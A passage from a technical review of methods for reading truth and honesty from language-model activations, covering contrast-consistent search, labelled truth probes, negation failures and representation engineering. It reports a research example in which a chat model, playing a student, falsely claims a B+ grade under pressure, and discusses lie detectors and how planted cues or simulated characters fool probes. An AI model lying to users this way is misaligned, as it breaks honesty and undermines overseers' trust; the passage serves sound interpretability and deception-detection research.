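Then the consistency loss is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(g, 1 − g)², which is also 0 because g is either 0 or 1. The averaged answer is g itself. The probe's answer is "Yes" for "Are cats mammals?", which has three words, and "No" for "Is Paris in France?", which has four, and the loss is 0 on both.

A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be converted into one that reports the chosen feature on every question. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the feature, the conversion replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same once the confidence term treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made.

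These proofs allow the probe to be any function, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that a linear probe might not be able to express the required function. A question has the same number of words in both halves of its pair, so a direction for word count alone would give p⁺ = p⁻. The probe needs a direction that combines word count with the answer, taking one value for "odd and Yes" or "even and No" and another for the other two cases. As with the two-entry activation in the section on information, a linear probe can read this combination only if the model has already computed it.

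This restriction matters less on small training sets. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, which gave 1,200 activations per prompt. A linear probe on activations with several thousand entries can fit any even split of the training questions into "Yes" and "No", just as it can fit random labels, though it would usually fail on new questions. The loss therefore can't single out truth, and experiments are needed to show which features a probe finds.

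### Planted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts and trained 50 probes per setting, which differed only in their random starting weights. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

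In a more realistic version, each prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Logistic regression trained with labels still predicted the sentiment in these experiments, so the activations did contain that information.

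The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so her opinion is a reasonable guess at how the text will continue. This doesn't excuse the method, which was meant to separate what a model knows from what it would write. However, the result doesn't establish that the probe had found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

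A third experiment removed that shortcut by having the probes classify a text on which Alice had not yet given an opinion. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Nearly half the probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer she would give on texts about companies, and did well on other topics. But in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce this result on three other models, and they also found that Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect.

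Farquhar and colleagues expected better consistency conditions to have the same problem. Representing what different people and groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expected many such sets of beliefs, whereas Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own view.

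### Salience does most of the work

If the loss does not select for truth, something else must explain why the method was more accurate than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues had already tested a simpler probe that used neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the direction in which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, as the probe. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for the full method. Emmons argued in 2023 that the contrast pairs therefore accounted for most of the method's accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues largely agreed.

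In an ordinary contrast pair, truth is one of the few things that change between the two texts. After normalisation has removed the effect of the last word, truth may well be the most salient difference left, meaning the one with the largest variance. Laurito and colleagues showed why the two methods tend to agree. Let X and Y be the scores of h⁺ and h⁻ along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so

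Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, meaning the probe is confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, meaning the probe is consistent. A direction along which the differences have high variance therefore tends to have low loss.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two losses separately on Llama-2-7B. On statements about which country a city is in, the full method was 99% accurate. It was 98% accurate with only the confidence loss, but 70% with only the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation. The gap persisted when they blocked the constant-0.5 solution in other ways, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that solution. They found that it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along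 a direction with almost no variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair looks consistent even if the direction has nothing to do with truth.

They proposed looking for directions along which the sum h⁺ + h⁻ varies little relative to the activations. This problem can be solved exactly, without a random starting point, and the solution is a ranked list of directions. Accuracy was similar to the original method's, but the list helped explain that method's failures. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as gracious guests from hungry ones. Its accuracy was only 53%, compared with 70% for the second direction.

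Nobody had planted sentiment in COPA, so this kind of failure also happens in ordinary data. Salience is a good explanation of the original results, but accepting it means giving up the claim that logic singles out truth. It also means that the user gets a list of directions and has to use labels, or at least inspect examples, to choose among them.

### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training. "Banana" appears in both halves of its pair, so its effect should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. They suggested that it does not cancel because the model also represents combinations of features, and the word changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative".

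Suppose that in one entry of the activation, the "positive" version exceeds the "negative" version by 5 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 3 when it ends in "Shed". If the words are equally common, normalising over the whole dataset subtracts the average difference, 4, and leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", a consistent yes-or-no feature that a probe can find. Normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts separately subtracts 5 from the first group and 3 from the second, which leaves 0 for both. The truth signal remains as long as each group contains as many positive reviews as negative ones, because its effects then average to zero within the group.

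In practice nobody knows the groups in advance. Laurito and colleagues averaged the two activations in each pair and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the averages. Averaging should cancel truth but keep whatever the two texts share. They then normalised each cluster separately. The table gives the accuracy in percent on film reviews for Mistral-7B, first with ordinary normalisation and then with cluster normalisation.

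| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53 / 77 | 56 / 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 / 81 | 68 / 69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation helps with cues that divide the data into clear clusters, but it did not make contrast-consistent search less dependent on the prompt. On a dataset of common claims, the search's accuracy rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor, and normalisation left both figures almost unchanged. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

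In a later test, however, cluster normalisation brought no appreciable improvement, even with a planted cue. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, along with a remark that a professor favoured one of the two answers. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the cue may not have produced clusters.

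### From probes to labels the model generates itself

Some researchers have kept the original method but changed what they measure. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied it to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements, and checked whether the probe's scores reversed properly when a statement was negated. As a control, the paper replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which made the scores worse for some models but not for others. This control can expose a probe that ignores negation, but it can't show that a probe that passes has found the model's beliefs rather than, for example, the tone of the statements.

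The larger change has been a move away from probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-wrote, introduced internal coherence maximisation, a method in which the model labels a dataset itself. The method scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. It starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

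| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Self-generated labels | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The figures are accuracies in percent. The existing labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary annotators' judgements for the third. The new method changes the model's weights, so this is not a comparison between two probes. It also relies on the model's predictions, so it no longer tests whether the activations hold information that the output does not show.

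Much simpler methods may work as well. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of the algorithm matter. One of its baselines shows the model examples that it labelled itself in an earlier round, and repeats this several times. According to Canavan and colleagues, this baseline's labels were about as accurate as the algorithm's and took far fewer resources to produce.

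*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a code for describing labels, so the most coherent labelling is the one with the shortest description. That labelling need not be true, so the theory also explains why the methods can fail. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured mentioning the sun.

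Canavan and colleagues then tested probes and prompting methods on data where features other than truth are more prominent. The professor's remark lowered most methods' accuracy on the mathematics problems by more than 10 percentage points, while changes of punctuation or tense lowered it much less for most methods. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt was about factual correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. The researchers warned that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there would be no correct labels to check against.

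They also varied the mix of examples, because a real collection of computer commands, for instance, is mostly harmless. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method separated malicious sequences from safe ones with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version.

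## Truth probes trained on labelled statements

Labels specify the property a probe is trained to detect, but researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know. To be useful, a truth probe has to work on statements unlike its training examples, and most research since 2023 has been about whether it can.

### From five topics to a sixth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. One of the false statements is "Alan Turing invented the power loom." They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and trained classifiers on its activations. The classifiers were small networks with three hidden layers, not linear probes. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on the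 sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30b, a larger model, and added a seventh dataset about capitals. At the fourth-to-last layer, accuracy ranged from 72.8% on animals to 97.3% on capitals. The capitals and cities datasets overlap substantially, which inflates the scores on both. On the other five topics the highest score was 83.1%, still far better than guessing, so the activations seem to carry some information about truth that is not tied to one topic.

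### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation keeps the topic and most of the words but reverses the label. In their first test, the training data had no negated statements and no statements on the test topic. In the second, they added the original versions of the test statements, along with negated statements from another topic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

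| Layer, from the end | Facts | Negated facts, first test | Negated facts, second test | Companies | Negated companies, first test | Negated companies, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six scores in the first test are below 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated statement the same answer as the original, so if it was 82% accurate on facts, it would be about 18% accurate on their negations. The probes scored around 37% to 41%, so the negation affected their answers, but far too little.

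Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, on negated facts, is less damaging than it looks. The training data contained only 550 negated statements, all about companies, which made up roughly 3% of the total. A probe could get most of them wrong and still do well in training.

Contrast-consistent search did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of statements and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57% despite a very low loss. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so it had learned to detect "not". Normalising the activations is meant to prevent this, but it is guaranteed to work only for linear classifiers, and this probe had a hidden layer.

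### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that more varied training data would not solve the problem completely. Training teaches a probe to predict labels, and the labels match the truth only if researchers leave out statements that are vague or disputed, such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, many other properties coincide or nearly coincide with truth. A probe might instead detect whether a statement is true and contains no negation, is true and easy to verify online, or is commonly believed, and it would still get good test results.

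Researchers can rule out some of the alternatives with counterexamples. For instance, they can use true statements that most people reject to separate truth from common belief. But separating "true" from "true and verifiable" would require true statements that nobody can verify, and researchers could not label those.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own forecasts. They argue that a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

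They did not conclude that language models have no beliefs. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later built a small example of this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so a model that can tell whether the text so far is accurate can better predict the next statement. Their model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false linearly.

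### Truth or merely probable text

Marks and Tegmark responded to the failure on negation with cleaner data. Each of their datasets uses one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y", and several have a negated or opposite version. For the false statements about cities, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones, so that a probe could not learn, for example, that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

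To find where LLaMA-2-13B might store a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They then swapped in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements in three places moved the verdict towards TRUE. The first was the city's name, where the activations presumably identify the city, and the second was the end of the prompt, where they hold the verdict. The third was the end of the statement, including the full stop, and the researchers trained their probes on activations from there.

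Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of means, θ, with a correction when the test data resemble the training data:

score = (Σ⁻¹θ)·h

Here Σ records how the entries of the activation vary together within each class. In the worked example from the first section, θ is (3, 1) and the corrected score is proportional to 5h₁ − h₂, as it was for LEACE. With the threshold at 11, this score classifies seven of the eight new statements correctly, one more than each of the earlier probes. The correction tilts the probe as logistic regression does, and Marks and Tegmark proved that the two directions are the same if both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance. They used θ without the correction on other datasets, where features may vary together differently.

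Probes transferred well in the larger models. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer even when the test statements had a completely different form.

True statements are often also probable text, so a truth probe might detect only probability. For the Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.95. For their negations it is −0.89, because the model tends to assign high probability to the correct translation even after "does not mean". As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual claims, half of it ending in the most likely next token and half in the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish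 statements but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The truth probes must therefore detect something besides probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not separate truth from what is commonly believed, so that part of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument still applies to their work.

### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the model uses the directions. They showed it two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third to judge. At the end of the third statement, they added the probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

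They measured how much the intervention changed the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Suppose this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the false-statement average to 0.4. The intervention has closed 1.0 of the 1.4 gap, so its effect is 0.71. An effect of 1 means that the model favours TRUE over FALSE as strongly for false statements as for true ones. The table lists the effect of making false statements look true, then the effect of making true ones look false.

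| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
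| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

Intervening along a direction learned from statements about cities can reverse the model's judgement of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that the model uses that direction. On the 13B model, mass-mean directions have far larger effects than logistic regression directions, as expected if logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the one the model uses.

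The last row is awkward because, on the 13B model, the mass-mean direction for probable text worked better than the one from the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, although only the latter came from a good truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggested this is because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements. If so, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing how the model represents a statement's truth and how much from changing how it represents the statement's plausibility. Repeating it on the negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would help separate the two.

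### A second direction for negation

*The Geometry of Truth* compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that separates true from false negations of those statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions were opposite in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark explained this by proposing that the model represents both truth and something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

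Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), turned this kind of explanation into a two-dimensional account, which they supported with experiments on Llama and Gemma models. An activation is roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but the opposite way round when the statement contains "not".

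Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. If h₁ runs from left to right and h₂ from bottom to top, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a tall rectangle:

| | Left (false) | Right (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "Paris is not in France" (−1, 2) | "Paris is in France" (1, 2) |
| Bottom | "Paris is in Japan" (−1, −2) | "Paris is not in Japan" (1, −2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements points from the bottom left corner to the top right. Its score is proportional to h₁ + 2h₂, which is 5 for the true affirmative statement and −5 for the false one. But the true negation scores −3 and the false one 3, so the probe gets both wrong. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the vertical differences cancel and the probe points right, so it classifies all four statements correctly.

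Whether the reversal happens depends on the lengths of the two directions. The affirmative probe points along t_G + t_P, and a true negation lies at t_G − t_P from the average, so its score is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The score is negative when t_P is longer than t_G, zero when they are equally long, and positive when t_G is longer. These three cases match, in that order, the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in successive layers.

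Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, because it ranked almost every false negation above every true one. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

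This does not contradict the explanation of the failure on negation, but it suggests that probing a later layer may be enough to fix the failure, which is easier than using a special two-dimensional probe.

### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the failure on the models, not the probes. They trained several kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes' performance depended on the model's training.

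The trend with capability is plausible, and Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar with number comparisons, but two of Bao and colleagues' choices weaken the evidence for it. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, even if the probe was barely better than guessing. They also tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Testing a later layer might have narrowed the gap between models.

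Probes trained on simple statements also worked to some extent on questions. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. By these figures, it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and almost two-thirds of the wrong ones. On multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the exam questions.

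### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two collections of trivia questions, but usually not between different subjects. Probes trained on several tasks and tested on a new one accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases.

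Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues described as nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values still, none above 0.31, between three question sets in five small models. "Orthogonal" is a loose description of some of these figures. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the main experiment's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

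The cosine can also be misleading. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they seem to be almost opposites. But if h₁ has a variance of 1 and h₂ a variance of 0.01, the second entry makes little difference to either score. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

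cos_Σ(a, b) = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

For these two probes it is 0.83. In their experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on that data is nearly perfect, any other probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well.

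Ying and colleagues tested statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others but failed on some kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the data, including the lies, did well on everything. They concluded that models have general truth directions as well as specific ones, based on these results and on experiments that erased particular directions.

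The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than the transfer between types. If one task uses h₁ and another uses h₂, a probe on h₁ + h₂ can work for both as long as the unused entry stays fairly constant, even though the model has no general direction. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that a joint probe merely combines separate directions, because adding their general direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while adding most of the specific directions made it slightly better.

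### Rewording the statements

A truth probe should also work when the wording changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so training only on the original wording could not explain a low score. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96 before the changes, but it fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the other changes, even though it did not make the text less predictable.

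Negation did not reduce the performance of non-linear probes that were trained on negated statements. This supports the explanation that information about truth is present in both affirmative and negated statements, but a probe trained on one kind decodes it incorrectly in the other.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model. This may not contradict the finding that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, because that finding came from transferring a probe to negated text, not from training a new one on damaged text. The larger model also has twice as many entries per activation as the 8B version, so a new probe may overfit more easily. Some of the decline must come from the statements themselves, since enough typing errors would make any sentence hard to understand. The models' own true-or-false answers also became less accurate, and for Llama 3.1 8B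 their accuracy fell faster than that of the probes.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the labels mean. Marks and Tegmark labelled true and false statements about facts the model had almost certainly learned. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, and when an answer is wrong, the model may not represent it as wrong. To predict such errors, a probe has to detect uncertainty or the difficulty of the question, which the model may represent differently in biology and arithmetic. Separate directions for correct answers are therefore compatible with a common direction for true statements about facts the model has learned.

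The standards for success also differ. Bao and colleagues would count an AUROC of 0.7 on a new task as a success, but Azizian and colleagues would count it as a failure if a probe trained on that task reached 0.9.

Small changes in the prompt also affect truth probes. Poulis and colleagues found that, in early and middle layers, asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the probe's direction almost orthogonal to the direction for the statement alone. The question also improved transfer between tasks. When a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" was tested on statements about cities, its average AUROC was 0.96 without an instruction and 1.0 with one. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with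 a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

Some failures have causes other than differences in method. Poulis and colleagues kept the model, layer and subject the same and changed only how much work it took to check a statement. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether the claims were true, but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

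## Representation engineering: reading a concept and intervening on it

A truth probe's accuracy shows what researchers can read from a model, and most of the studies in the previous section measured only accuracy. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed combining representation reading with representation control. Representation reading, a form of linear probing, finds a direction for a concept in activation space and scores new activations along it. Representation control uses that direction to change what the model does, which can provide evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

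### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues called their reading method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. To find a direction for honesty, they took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and gave each one to a chat model twice, once telling it to be honest and once telling it to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at every token of the statement, because a model has to be honest or dishonest throughout a reply, not only at its end. Then they subtracted each "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one at the same token, which cancels much of what the two texts share, such as their topic.

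The direction is the first principal component of these differences. Zou and colleagues called it the reading vector, v, and scored a new activation h by v·h, as with any linear probe. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough to find the direction.

Principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. If every difference is "honest minus dishonest", this subtraction removes the direction the researchers want to find. Suppose four differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). After the subtraction they vary only in the second entry, so the first component is (0, 1), which has nothing to do with honesty. Zou and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of every second difference. The four become (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1), which average zero, and the first component is (1, 0). The difference of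 means gives the same direction here, and the two methods will generally agree when most pairs differ in the same way.

For a concept such as truth, which has no instruction to vary, the prompt asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a statement. The method takes the activation from the last token and computes the differences between pairs of statements. When Zou and colleagues left out the corresponding request in an experiment on utility (how desirable a situation is), accuracy fell sharply.

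The method needs a few labels, although the researchers described it as unsupervised because the statements need none. For honesty, they know which instruction went with which activation, and that works as a label. They also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end meant "true", because the sign is as arbitrary as in contrast-consistent search.

### Reading honesty and truth

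On held-out examples, the honesty vector was over 90% accurate at identifying which instruction the model had received. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by summing the negated scores over 20 middle layers at each token. They ran it on conversations in which the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to lie. In one, the model plays a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade of D−. The model first admits to the D−. When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the detector responds more strongly.

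The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better", although they come from the reply in which the model recommends honesty. Zou and colleagues thought this showed that the detector also detects when the model is thinking about lying, but it may simply respond to lying as a topic. Their indicator for immorality had a similar fault and responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. The conversations are illustrations. Zou and colleagues did not report a false positive rate for them and left a full evaluation to later work.

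They tested this quantitatively on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The standard multiple-choice score is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. The table compares this score with two alternatives for the LLaMA-2 chat models. The middle column is based on the model's ratings, in words, of how true each answer was. The last column gives the range across reading vectors derived from three different sets of examples.

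| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues distinguished truthfulness (not asserting falsehoods) from honesty (asserting what one believes). They concluded that the models' low scores were largely due to dishonesty, because the models often had the right answer internally and knowingly gave another.

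The middle column makes this hard to accept. Ranking answers by probability doesn't test whether the model rates them as true, since a misconception can be probable text because many people repeat it. On average, prompting the model for a rating closed more than half of the gap between the standard score and the reading vector's score. For the 13B model, prompting did better than one of the three vectors. Only the smallest model had a large gap between the score from its activations and the scores from its outputs under both methods.

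### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues stated that an accurate reading vector is evidence only of correlation. They listed four kinds of experiment for evaluating a direction.

| Test | What the researcher does | What success supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Scores new examples along the direction | The property is predictable | The model may not use it |
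| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction | The output responds to the direction | The model may normally reach its output another way |
| Termination | Removes the direction | The model needs it | The removal may have damaged something else |
| Recovery | Removes the whole concept, then restores only the direction | The direction is sufficient | The first removal may have been incomplete |

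Adding a direction v means replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove the direction, Zou and colleagues subtracted the component of h along v, as in one round of amnesic probing.

The tests correspond to stages of the older debate. Ravichander and colleagues had shown that a probe can find a property the model had no reason to use, so high accuracy on a correlation test does not show that the model uses the property. Manipulation partly addresses this objection, because changing a direction that later layers ignored could not change the output. Termination is the test that amnesic probing and LEACE perform, and it has the same problems. Recovery is closest to the check in which Elazar and colleagues restored a deleted label, except that recovery restores the direction itself. Zou and colleagues mostly ran the correlation and manipulation tests.

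### A good reader can be a poor lever

They ran three of the tests on directions for utility in the 13B model, using pairs of short scenarios, one more desirable than the other. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They counted how often a sentiment classifier gave the higher score to the continuation with the direction added.

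Logistic regression produced the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Another direction, called the prompt difference, was accurate and effective at steering the model, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference of means did best overall across the three tests. Sentiment is only a rough stand-in for utility, but the result agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found when they used logistic regression and difference-of-means directions to change a model's verdicts.

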